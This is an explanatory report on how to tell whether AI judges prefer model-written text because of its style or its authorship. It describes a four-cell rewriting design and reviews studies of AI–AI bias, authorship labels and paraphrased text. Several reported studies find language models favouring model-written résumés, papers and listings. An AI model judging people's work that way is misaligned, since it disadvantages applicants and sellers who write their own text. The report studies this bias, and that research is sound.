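# Two-way style rewriting: separating how a text is written from who wrote it

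## Why a preference for model-written text is hard to interpret

Two-way style rewriting is an experimental method for finding out why a judge prefers a text by a language model to a text by a person, or the reverse. A language model is a program, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that learns from a very large body of text and writes new text in answer to a prompt. Researchers rewrite texts by people to read like a model's work, and texts by a model to read like a person's. They then show the versions to a judge, which may be a person or another model, and check whether its choices follow the style or the original author.

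The question matters in practice because organisations now use language models to screen job applications and grade essays, and shoppers ask them for recommendations. If models prefer model-written text, people who write their own are at a disadvantage, and the remedy depends on the cause. Sellers and applicants can learn a writing style, or pay for it, if style is the cause. But if the model-written texts are simply more useful to the reader, the preference may not be a problem.

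### The finding

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known evidence of a preference for model-written text in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia's plot summaries of 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote descriptions of the same items. The same five models then chose between the human description and the model's.

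Suppose a seller describes a desk lamp like this: "Solid little clamp lamp. Fits desks up to 5 cm thick, bends wherever you point it. No bulb in the box, sorry. Mine has been on the workbench for two years." In the product experiment, GPT-4 would first reduce this listing to a structured list of facts, following instructions to leave out flavour text and prose. A model would then write a new description from the product's title and the list, without seeing the seller's sentences. It might write: "Brighten your workspace with this versatile clamp lamp. Its flexible arm directs light exactly where you need it, and the sturdy clamp fits desks up to 5 cm thick. Bulb sold separately."

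The choosing model saw both descriptions and had to recommend one of the two products, so it was asked to judge the products, using the descriptions as evidence. It answered in free text, and a second query turned the answer into a choice. The researchers ran every pair in both orders because several models tended to pick whichever item came first. On products, Llama did so 73% of the time. Swapping the order keeps this tendency from favoring either text, but the tendency still pulls the measured preference toward 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item in 80% of cases and the model-written text in 90% of the rest. Overall, it picks the model-written text 58% of the time.

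For papers and films, the models got their facts elsewhere. They wrote each abstract from the paper's full text and were asked to match the length of the human abstract, because otherwise they wrote two to three times as much. For films, they had only the title and year, so they had to supply the plot from what they had learned in training.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same comparisons without knowing who wrote each text. They judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the model's text.

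| Writer of the model text | Item | Models choosing it | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56 | 57 |

All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so the product result does not depend on one unusual model. Żatuchin (2026) confirmed these figures in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* using the counts in the study's public repository.

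Laurito and colleagues consider two explanations. One is a halo effect, in which reading model-written prose makes a model more favourable, for no good reason, towards whatever the prose describes. The other is that models may be better than people at writing this kind of text, in which case preferring their work is sound judgement. The researchers add that a halo effect could have more than one source. Human prose sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and a model with ordinary social prejudices might rate those texts lower, giving model-written prose an advantage because it lacks such signs.

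Telling the model to write sales copy does not explain the preference. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used a prompt that told the writing model to make the product attractive to buyers. The researchers noticed that the resulting descriptions tended to overstate, so they tried a second prompt without that request. GPT-4 chose the text written by GPT-4 88% of the time with the sales instruction and 87% without it.

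### One lamp, two descriptions, four differences

To say what the choosing models might be reacting to, one needs some terms, and the lamp will do for all of them.

*Origin* is who produced the first version of a text, a person or a language model, regardless of later changes. The seller's listing has human origin. *Style* is the text's wording, sentence structure, tone and formatting. "No bulb in the box, sorry" and "Bulb sold separately" differ in little besides style. *Content* is what the text tells the reader, such as the thickness of the desk or the missing bulb. *Quality* is how well the text does its job, which for a listing means helping a buyer decide. Quality depends on both content and style, so no definition can completely separate it from style. For example, making a sentence clearer changes its style and, for most readers, also improves it.

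An *identity label* is a statement to the judge, true or false, about who wrote a text, such as "written by GPT-4". Neither the lamp descriptions above nor the texts in Laurito and colleagues' experiments had identity labels.

The two lamp descriptions differ in origin and style, but also in content, despite the list of facts. The model's version leaves out the two years on the workbench, which an instruction to drop flavour text would probably remove, though a buyer might reasonably take them as a sign that the lamp lasts. It also adds the word "sturdy", which has no source. It is unclear whether the model's version is a better or worse listing. With films, the content matches even less closely, because nothing tied the model's summary to the facts in the human one.

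### Why the human judges do not settle it

Laurito and colleagues included the research assistants to address the skill explanation. They reason that if model prose carried real signs of a better product, people would notice them too. They therefore treat the rate at which people prefer model text as the most that quality can explain, and count anything above it as bias. For GPT-4's product descriptions, the excess is 53 percentage points.

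People and models judged the same pairs of texts, so the gap between their preferences shows that they disagree, but not which feature of the texts they disagree about. In the lamp example, models might favor the complete sentences about each feature, people might like the remark about the workbench, or people might be tired of being told to brighten their workspace. The first explanation is perhaps about quality, the second about content and the third about style. Any of them could produce the gap between 89% and 36%, even if authorship itself affected neither group's choices.

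The ceiling assumes that people notice every legitimate sign of quality that a model notices. The 2024 version of the study acknowledges that models might be "superhuman" shoppers but considers bias more likely. Where people also like model-written text, less of the models' preference for it is left unexplained. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, and the gap between people and models disappears on GPT-3.5's film summaries.

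People are not a neutral baseline either, so subtracting a human rate from a model rate wrongly attributes the whole difference to the model. In *AI–AI bias*, people chose GPT-4's product text well under half the time, so part of the 53-point difference reflects their own preference for the seller's version. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of generative AI in global health, also found that human raters favoured answers by fellow humans, and more strongly than AI judges favoured answers from their own model family. The odds ratio for a higher rating was 2.65 for people, 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5, where 1 would mean no preference.

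A smaller problem is how undecided answers were counted. People could answer that they had no preference, and the counts in the 2024 version by Laurito and colleagues imply that these answers stayed in the total. People chose GPT-3.5's product text in 94 of 322 answers, or 29%. The researchers left out the models' undecided answers, and doing the same for people gives 94 of 279, or 34%. The published paper also reports 29% for that comparison, so it may include people's undecided answers too. A five-point correction barely changes the product result, but it would matter for papers, where the gap on GPT-3.5's abstracts is only 11 points. The researchers call the human test preliminary.

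PNAS, which published the study, also carried an exchange of letters about it. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) pointed out that nobody had told the models who wrote the texts, so they might have chosen based on "superficial stylistic regularities" that current models favour, without recognising AI authorship. He added that human texts, particularly amateur ones, might look less polished even when their substance is equal, and asked for a statistical analysis of the style and for human texts by experts.

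In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that the product descriptions and abstracts were typically expert work already, since sellers often hire professionals and academics work hard on their abstracts. Volunteers wrote the film summaries on Wikipedia, but the reply defends using them because many other sites reuse Wikipedia's text. They repeated that they define the bias as the amount by which models' preference for model-written text exceeds humans' preference for it. They accepted that one could describe the result as models reacting to stylistic regularities typical of AI text, with an added halo effect, but argued that this would still be a defect, because the style of a listing is poor evidence about the product. That seems right as far as it goes, and it means the two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to call them. But a professional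 author does not guarantee a text as good as the model's, and the reply offers no new data on this point. Both sides call for experiments that separate the possible causes.

The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication with models from 2025 or 2026. Related work suggests that the preference persists. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers favoured research papers written by models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied résumés. According to a university summary, TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, the screening models may favour résumés written by the same model over those written by people or competing systems. However, models chose product text by GPT-4 much more often than text by GPT-3.5, so the rates depend on which model does the writing, and there is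 little reason to expect the percentages in the table to be the same today.

### How origin can reach an unlabelled judge

If a judge isn't told who wrote a text, authorship can affect its preference only through the text itself. Suppose the seller and the model had written identical descriptions of the lamp. The judge might still prefer whichever copy came first, but it couldn't favor the seller's, because it would have no way to tell which copy that was.

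A preference for model-written text must be a response to something in the text. This could be the style, the choice and order of facts, a typing error, or a pattern in word choice that no human reader would notice. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the strongest current models can identify a human or AI author from a single text, so such signals exist and models can detect them.

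Even if a judge can tell that a model wrote a text, that may not affect its choice. It might prefer the smoother lamp listing for its smoothness, without forming anything like a guess about the author. Or it might pick up the traces of a model's writing, conclude something like "a model wrote this", and let that conclusion influence its choice. An experiment without authorship labels can't distinguish these cases, because the choice is the same in both. It therefore helps to know what models do when they are told who wrote a text.

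### What a label does by itself

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each from the plainest telling and a one-line instruction. Then 556 people and 13 models judged which of the two versions better matched the target style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw each version labeled with its true author, and some saw the two labels swapped. A second study used 14 models as both writers and judges. The figures are the percentage of choices that went to the AI text.

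| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift, true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 | 25.8 points |

Since the texts were the same in all three conditions, the label alone produced the shift, which favoured whichever text was labelled human. All 13 models in the first study shifted more than the human average. The original labels were uneven because they paired a famous author's name with "AI-generated", so Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The shift stayed about as large.

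One striking case is an exercise that forbids the letter *e*. Wright's translation obeys the rule, while GPT-4's attempt breaks it nine times. Models chose the faulty text in 28.9% of runs when it was labeled correctly and in 63.9% when it was labeled as human-written, and some justified the choice by praising it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often when it was labeled as human-written, with the rate falling from 38.7% to 18.2%.

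This result is compatible with Laurito and colleagues' finding that models favour model-written text, because the two studies measure different things. Without labels, the 13 models were almost evenly split between GPT-4 and Queneau, so the strong preference in the product experiment evidently does not extend to every kind of writing. With labels, they marked the AI text down. If a model choosing between products inferred that a machine had written one of the listings, and treated that inference the way these models treated a label, it should have chosen that listing less often. The models in the product experiment chose such listings more often, which is some evidence that the preference in *AI–AI bias* depends on features of the text rather than on a belief about the author. The evidence is limited because matching a literary style and recommending a product are different tasks, and most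 of the models were different too.

A label can shift a model's choices by 25 points or more even when the text is unchanged, so an experiment on style and origin has to either withhold labels or vary them as a separate factor.

### Who wrote a rewritten text?

The definition of model-written text still needs defending. Suppose a model rewrites the seller's listing in its own style but keeps every fact, including the workbench. Is the new text human-written or model-written?

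Researchers have treated paraphrased text both as the original author's and as the paraphraser's, often without noticing that they were making a choice. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) describes this disagreement. People who study how to evade detectors of AI text usually assume that paraphrasing doesn't change who the author is, so if a detector no longer names the original source, they count that as the detector's failure. People who build collections of AI text often have a model paraphrase human writing, which assumes that the paraphraser becomes the author.

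Tripto and colleagues measured how a classifier's accuracy at identifying authors changes depending on whether a paraphrased text is credited to its original author or to the paraphraser. They took texts from seven sources (people and six language models) and had four paraphrasing systems rewrite each text three times in succession. On the original texts, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.77. After a single paraphrase by ChatGPT, the score fell by 57.1% if the original author counted as the right answer, and by 6.9% if ChatGPT did. The paraphrases also differed from the originals much more in style than in content.

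A classifier that relies heavily on style will do better under the rule that gives authorship to whoever supplied the style, so we can't tell from these numbers who the author really is. Tripto and colleagues conclude that who counts as the author depends on the purpose. In disputes over plagiarism or copyright, where the ideas matter most, they would leave authorship with the first writer. For detecting AI text, where style matters most, they would give it to a paraphraser that has changed the text substantially. They also allow for shared authorship if rewriting by models becomes as ordinary as grammar correction.

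The four-cell design, an experiment that crosses human and model origin with human and model style, assigns origin to the first writer, so the lamp listing keeps its human origin however thoroughly a model rewrites it. If changing the style also changed the origin, there could be no human-origin text in model style, and the experiment couldn't vary the two separately. Origin in this design therefore means less than authorship does in the everyday sense. The seller no longer supplies the sentences in the rewritten listing, only the decision to mention the missing bulb and the workbench, perhaps their order, and any traces of the old wording that the model failed to remove.

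## The four-cell design and what its comparisons estimate

If a listing's origin is whoever first wrote it, even after someone else rewrites it, one lamp can have four listings. Two already exist, one by the seller and one by the model. A rewriter (a model or a person) creates the other two by putting the seller's listing into model style and the model's listing into human style, keeping the facts of each.

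| | Human style | Model style |
|---|---|---|
| Human origin | HH: the seller's listing, untouched | HM: "This solid, compact clamp lamp fits desks up to 5 cm thick and bends to any angle. Bulb not included. The seller's own lamp has served on a workbench for two years." |
| Model origin | MH: "Clamp lamp, good for most jobs. Arm bends so the light goes where you want it. Sturdy clamp, takes desks up to 5 cm. You'll need a bulb." | MM: the model's listing, untouched |

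The first letter of each label stands for the origin and the second for the style. The rewriter may change only a listing's style, so both human-origin listings mention the workbench and both model-origin listings use the word "sturdy".

No published study seems to have run all four cells with language models choosing between human-origin and model-origin texts. Two studies that ran part of the design are described below. The derivations before them are this report's own, and the numbers in the lamp example are invented.

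### Dividing a gap between style and origin

Let HH, HM, MH and MM also stand for how much a judge likes the texts in each cell. Suppose the judge sees each listing beside the same rival lamp, and the researcher counts how often the judge recommends our lamp. Over many products, the rates are HH 0.40, HM 0.64, MH 0.49 and MM 0.65.

The style effect is the average change in preference when only style changes, from human to model. The researcher can observe that change twice, once in the human-origin texts and once in the model-origin texts:

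Style effect = ½[(HM − HH) + (MM − MH)] = ½[0.24 + 0.16] = 0.20

The origin effect is the average change when only origin changes:

Origin effect = ½[(MH − HH) + (MM − HM)] = ½[0.09 + 0.01] = 0.05

The interaction is the difference between the two style changes. Here it is negative, because model style does more for the seller's listing than for the model's:

Interaction = (MM − MH) − (HM − HH) = 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08

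Adding the style effect to the origin effect gives MM − HH, because the rewritten cells cancel. This is the gap between the two untouched listings, 0.25 here, and it is all that an experiment without rewriting can measure. Subtracting the origin effect from the style effect gives HM − MH, or 0.15. The design therefore splits a known gap between style and origin, and the rewritten texts affect only the split. Any flaw in the rewriting that raises the style estimate lowers the origin estimate by the same amount.

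The style effect and the origin effect are different kinds of quantity, because a researcher can impose a style on a text but not an origin. The seller's listing and the model's began as different texts, so the origin effect includes every difference between the first drafts that survived the rewriting, such as the workbench, the word "sturdy" and any skill in deciding what a buyer needs to know. An origin effect of 0.05 wouldn't show that the judge recognises other models or favours them.

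### Why two directions beat one

Passing a text through a rewriter can change how much a judge likes it, whatever style the instructions ask for. A model might correct the seller's punctuation on the way to either style, for example. Call this rewriting effect r, and suppose that it simply adds to a true style effect s and a true origin effect o. Compared with the seller's untouched listing, the cells then stand as follows:

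- HM is higher by s + r
- MH is higher by o + r
- MM is higher by s + o

A researcher who rewrites only the human texts, which requires less rewriting than doing both, would estimate the style effect as HM − HH, which is s + r, and the origin effect as MM − HM, which is o − r. With the lamp's numbers, these are 0.24 and 0.01. A researcher who rewrites only the model texts would get s − r for style and o + r for origin, or 0.16 and 0.09. Using the same judge and the same products, the first researcher would attribute nearly all of the 0.25 gap to style, while the second would attribute less than two thirds of it to style.

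Averaging over both directions cancels r, since r raises one style comparison and lowers the other, and does the same to the two origin comparisons. The interaction still includes r and becomes (s − r) − (s + r), or −2r. An r of 0.04 produces an interaction of −0.08, the figure for the lamp, so model style may help both listings equally. But a real interaction of −0.08 with no rewriting effect would give the same four preferences. The data can't separate the two explanations because the researcher has four numbers and five unknowns (a baseline, a style effect, an origin effect, an interaction and a rewriting effect).

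The cancellation also requires the two rewriting effects to be equal. Suppose the rewriter adds p to the seller's listing and q to the model's. The style estimate is then s + (p − q)/2 and the origin estimate is o − (p − q)/2, so any difference between p and q biases them in opposite directions. The two effects will probably differ, because a hastily typed listing has more errors to correct than a model's. If p is 0.08 and q is zero, a true style effect of 0.20 gives an estimate of 0.24, and a true origin effect of 0.05 gives an estimate of 0.01. Rewriting only the human texts would have given 0.28 and −0.03, so rewriting the model texts as well halves the error here.

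### When the style changes only partway

So far we have assumed that the rewrites reach their target style. Suppose instead that they fall short, and that the judge is influenced by style (s is 0.20) but not by origin. The rewriter moves the seller's listing 90% of the way to model style. It moves the model's listing only halfway to human style, so the result still reads a little like an advertisement.

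Changing the style of the seller's listing now gains 0.9 × 0.20, or 0.18. The corresponding comparison for the model's listing gives 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.10, so the average is 0.14. In general, if the rewrites cover fractions a and b of the distance, the style estimate is s(a + b)/2. The style and origin estimates must add up to the 0.20 gap between the untouched texts, so the remaining 0.06 appears as an origin effect, even though origin has no effect on the judge.

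The table sets this case beside the two earlier ones.

| What the rewriting did | True style, origin | HH | HM | MH | MM | Estimated style, origin | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added 0.04 to both texts | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.20, 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Added 0.08 to the human-origin text only | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.24, 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Moved style 90% and 50% of the way | 0.20, 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.14, 0.06 | −0.08 |

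All three rows have the same interaction, so a researcher can't use it to work out what went wrong. The origin estimates are more worrying because the real effect in the first row (0.05) is almost the same size as the spurious one in the last (0.06). A small positive origin effect is therefore weak evidence that anything besides style matters, unless the researcher also measures how far each rewrite shifted the style.

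Rewriters can also overshoot. If both rewrites went 20% past their target, as parodies would, the same judge's scores would give a style estimate of 0.24 and an origin estimate of −0.04, wrongly suggesting a bias against model-written text.

### Giving every text one pass

The rewriting effect, r, enters the interaction because the rewriter changes only two of the four cells. The researcher can remove it by having the rewriter produce human-style and model-style versions of both the seller's listing and the model's listing. Every cell then includes r, so it cancels from the interaction and both main effects. If the researcher also keeps the originals, the difference between the seller's original listing and its human-style rewrite measures r directly.

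When the rewriting effect varies, the result of equal passes depends on why it varies. Suppose rewriting adds 0.08 to anything the seller wrote, because the seller makes typing errors and the model doesn't. An equal pass removes the errors from both human-origin texts, which returns the style estimate to the true 0.20. The origin estimate drops to −0.03, because the errors were part of the seller's disadvantage. That estimate is arguably correct, but only for texts whose typing errors have been removed.

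Suppose the rewriter writes better in model style, adding 0.08 to the score whenever it uses that style, whoever wrote the first draft. Equal passes then give a style estimate of 0.28, which is further from the truth than the plain design's 0.24, because the 0.08 is now added to the model-style cells in both rows. No arrangement of passes can fix this. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) relies on a similar cancellation when it rewrites a text twice and compares the two rewrites. Its proof assumes that the side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the other effects.

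An equal pass also has a drawback, because a model that rewrites the seller's listing in human style may leave some of its own phrasing behind. In the example of incomplete transfer, if the rewrite drifted a fifth of the way towards model style, the style estimate would fall from 0.14 to 0.12. This is a reason to keep the untouched originals in the experiment.

### A benchmark with texts of both origins

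Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built something close to the model-style half of this design to test detectors of AI text. They began with 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, a third each from BBC news articles, Reddit stories and general web pages. For every human text, each of four small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, wrote a new text on the same topic and rewrote both the human text and its own new text. Both rewrites used nearly the same instructions to preserve the meaning and change the wording.

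No one asked the models to write in a model style, so the rewrites have whatever style these models use by default. The table gives the percentage of texts that each of three detectors caught, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flags 1% of the human originals. Two older detectors caught under 3% of every kind of text, so their results are of little use.

| Version | Nearest cell | FastDetectGPT | Binoculars | RADAR |
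|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model text | MM, untouched | 91.2 | 93.5 | 66.8 |
| Model text, rewritten by the same model | MM after one pass | 78.3 | 83.0 | 64.6 |
| Human text, rewritten by a model | HM | 30.8 | 15.1 | 12.2 |

The middle row shows that rewriting a model's text lowers detection by these detectors by only 2 to 13 points, so most of the loss on rewritten human text must come from something other than the rewriting. Detection differs by 48 to 68 points between the two kinds of rewrite, even though both have been through the same model once. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark that repeatedly paraphrases human and model texts, found a similar asymmetry. RADAR detected paraphrased model text well, with an AUC of 0.909 (0.5 is chance), but its AUC on paraphrased human text was between 0.526 and 0.748.

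Perrone and Romano don't call the difference an origin effect on detection, because the models changed the human texts much more than their own. The average edit distance was 0.602 for human text and 0.348 for model text, where 0 means no change. They recommend repeating the comparison with rewrites of equal strength. Unequal editing may not be the main problem, though, since heavier editing by a model ought to bring a text closer to a model's style and make it easier to detect. Incomplete style transfer fits the results at least as well, because the model's own text was in model style from the start, while the human text may have been only partly converted.

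The content differs too. When writing a new text, the model saw only a topic (a news summary, a story prompt or the first two sentences of a web page), so its text is not a paraphrase of the human source and the facts can be quite different, as they could in the film summaries of *AI–AI bias*. The benchmark also has no texts in human style except the originals, and its detectors are built to find traces of a model, whereas judges express a preference. So it offers half of the design and is mainly useful here as a warning about unequal rewriting strength.

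### The same paper in two opposite styles

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied preferences by rewriting papers in two directions. The sample was 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper to sound more confident and, separately, more hesitant. It also wrote one version with features typical of native English writers and one with features typical of non-native writers, without adding grammatical errors. Its instructions were to leave every claim, number and technical term unchanged.

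Six models then reviewed the papers. Each saw one version at a time, wrote a full review and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. The main comparison was always between two rewrites by the same model, so both versions had been rewritten once. The reviewers also rated the untouched papers.

| Reviewer | Confident version higher (%) | Hesitant version higher (%) | Tie (%) | Mean rating: original | Mean rating: confident | Mean rating: hesitant |
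|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 72 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 54 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 37 | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 39 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 55 | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 26 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers rated the confident version higher more often than the hesitant one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant version.

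A one-way experiment would have compared the originals only with Claude Opus 5's more confident rewrites. Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean rating was 0.10 lower for those rewrites, so the experiment would have wrongly suggested that it dislikes confident writing. Comparing the two rewrites with each other shows that it prefers the more confident version by 0.41 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated both versions more than half a point below the originals. The cause of these drops is unclear. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each section without seeing the others, which may have made the papers less coherent, but the study doesn't test this.

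Most of the difference between the confident and hesitant versions comes from heavy hedging in the hesitant ones. The originals contained 1.5 hedging words (such as "may" and "suggests") per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hesitant versions 13.6. In further tests on three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident papers lowered all three reviewers' ratings, while removing the emphatic words that Claude Opus 5 had added clearly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings. Adding emphatic words to the hesitant papers lowered the ratings. The reviewers therefore seem to penalise hedging rather than reward confidence. Hedging may also be more than style, since "this may work" claims less than "this works".

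The six reviewers treated native and non-native versions nearly equally, and none showed a significant difference. To check that the method could detect a difference, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to give substantial weight to writing style and repeated the test on 126 papers. Four of the six then clearly favoured the native version, GPT-5.5 by a ratio of 6.8 to 1. This makes the earlier null result more believable for those four. It gives less support to the null result for Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7, which showed no significant preference even when told to weigh style.

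For 126 papers, the researchers also produced all four combinations of the two kinds of style, then compared the native but hesitant version with the non-native but confident one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 24% of the papers and the native version higher for 4%. The equivalent comparison in the four-cell design is HM against MH, where a judge influenced mainly by style should choose differently from one influenced mainly by origin. But every paper in this study came from a conference submission, so the study has only one kind of origin and can't estimate an origin effect.

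### Choosing, scoring and presentation order

A judge can choose between two texts or score them separately, and the format affects the result. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when choosing between the two, and in 9% when scoring them separately. On another set of answers, which followed their instructions equally well, the judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct choices but gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases.

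Tripathi and colleagues regard scoring as the more reliable format, which is sensible for measuring quality. For an experiment about style, the better format is probably the one that matches the intended use, such as direct choice for a shopping assistant that picks between listings, or scoring for an essay grader. One shouldn't compare the size of a style effect from direct choices with one from scores.

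Scores also tend to be coarse. In the peer-review study, ties made up between a quarter and three quarters of the comparisons. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) found that three values made up 76% of the scores Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave on a 0-to-10 scale with one decimal place. A tie may hide a small preference that shows up only when the researcher averages many items.

Preferences close to 0 or 1 distort the interaction. Suppose model style always triples the odds that the judge recommends the lamp. A listing that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.67, but one that starts at 0.80 rises only to 0.92. The interaction is then about −0.14, even though style triples the odds in both cases. Researchers can check for this by also calculating the effects on log-odds.

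When a judge chooses directly between two versions, the comparison has to be run in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) originally tested formatting by always putting the version with headings and bullet points first, so a judge that tended to pick the first answer would have appeared to prefer formatting. The researchers then added 50 pairs with the positions reversed and averaged the two sets.

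Averaging removes the false preference but leaves the pull toward 50% that Laurito and colleagues described. If the habit of picking the first text is equally strong in every cell, it shrinks the style and origin effects by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Because the effects themselves are smaller, their absolute sizes aren't comparable across judges with different habits.

### Counting products, not answers

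Suppose an experiment uses 200 products with four listings each and asks the judge about every listing ten times. The 8,000 answers come from only 200 products, so the researcher should calculate a style effect and an origin effect for each product from its four cells, average each effect over the products, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the effects vary between products.

Popov's filename experiments show how much this matters. He gave three models four documents he had written and changed only the filename, for instance from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Each model marked every document 152 times under each name. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a document 0.10 points less under its own name than under a rival's, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to −0.06. The interval excludes zero, but the difference varied widely between documents. It was −0.56 for part of a book and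 +0.75 for an exam answer.

The narrow interval applies only to those four documents. If we treat them as a sample of documents in general, the four separate effects give a standard error of about 0.30 instead of the published 0.02, and the average effect could easily be zero or positive. More repeats would have made the estimates for these four documents more precise without showing whether the effect holds for others. Popov acknowledges that four documents are too few for the usual correction. For a second experiment, he had three models write texts from 30 different briefs, cut the repeats to 12 and used the brief as the unit of analysis.

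*Small Is Enough* (2026), a study of rewriting AI-edited text to match a particular person's style, handled the same problem. Five judges gave 400 ratings to versions of eight paragraphs. No judge saw two versions of a paragraph in the same batch, so judges could not compare them directly. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers resampled whole paragraphs, keeping all versions of each one together. Eight paragraphs are still a very small sample, however the ratings are analyzed.

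Having many items also compensates for erratic judges. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, several times its 0.22-point preference for confident papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues could still detect the preference because they had 504 papers and compared the two versions of each. But they used only one rewriter, Claude Opus 5. Adding papers makes the result more certain for its texts, but can't show whether another rewriter would have produced the same preference.

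## Rewriting human text into model style

To fill the HM cell, a researcher gives a model a human-written text and asks for a new version. The wording of the request determines how much of the person's work remains and how much the model may improve the text.

### Paraphrase, polish or start again

The table shows three ways of rewriting the seller's listing for the clamp lamp: "Solid little clamp lamp. Fits desks up to 5 cm thick, bends wherever you point it. No bulb in the box, sorry. Mine has been on the workbench for two years." The rewrites are invented.

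| Method | Request to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Keep the meaning and change the wording | "A small, solid lamp that clamps to desks up to 5 cm thick and bends in any direction. The box does not contain a bulb. The seller has kept one on a workbench for two years." |
| Polish | Improve clarity and flow, and keep every claim | "Solid, compact clamp lamp for desks up to 5 cm thick. The flexible arm puts light wherever you need it. Please note that the bulb is not included. Mine has served reliably on my workbench for two years." |
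| Extract and regenerate | List the facts, then write a new listing from the list alone | "Bring flexible lighting to any desk up to 5 cm thick with this versatile clamp lamp. Simply attach it, adjust the angle and get to work. Bulb sold separately." |

Of the options here, paraphrasing best preserves human origin. Every statement in the new text matches one in the original, and the seller still decides what to mention and in what order. Because the request names no style, the model uses its own, as this cell requires. A cautious paraphrase, however, may only partly adopt that style.

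Polishing also keeps the text's human origin, but it asks the model to improve the text, so a judge that prefers the result may be right to. Asking for improvement closely resembles how applicants and sellers use these models, but it makes polishing a poor test of whether a judge prefers the style itself. Polishing can also change what a text claims, as "reliably" does here.

With extraction, the new text keeps only the human choices that are recorded in the list of facts. If the list includes the workbench, the new listing keeps the seller's decision to mention it. If not, the listing is hardly different from one the model might have written from a manufacturer's data sheet. The product descriptions in *AI–AI bias* came from lists without flavour text, so it makes more sense to treat them as model-origin. The boundary between human and model origin isn't sharp, and a researcher who wants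 a clear HM cell should probably avoid extraction.

With any rewriting method, comparing the rewrite with the untouched original gives HM − HH, which is the style effect plus the rewriting effect. Researchers have made this comparison, or a similar one, in studies of search systems, résumé screeners and judges of research ideas.

### Search systems that rank the rewrite higher

A neural retriever in a search system converts a query and each passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. It isn't meant to judge how well a passage is written. If it ranks a model's paraphrase above the human original, the rewriting has changed something that affects the relevance score. Researchers call the tendency to rank model-written text higher source bias.

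*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Each dataset pairs human-written passages with rewrites by Llama 2, an older Meta model. The rewrites are meant to preserve the meaning, and they go into the same pool as the originals, so every passage competes with its own rewrite. For each query, the researchers took the top five results and subtracted the model-written share from the human-written share, giving higher ranks more weight. A score of 1 means all five results are human-written, and −1 means all five are Llama 2's.

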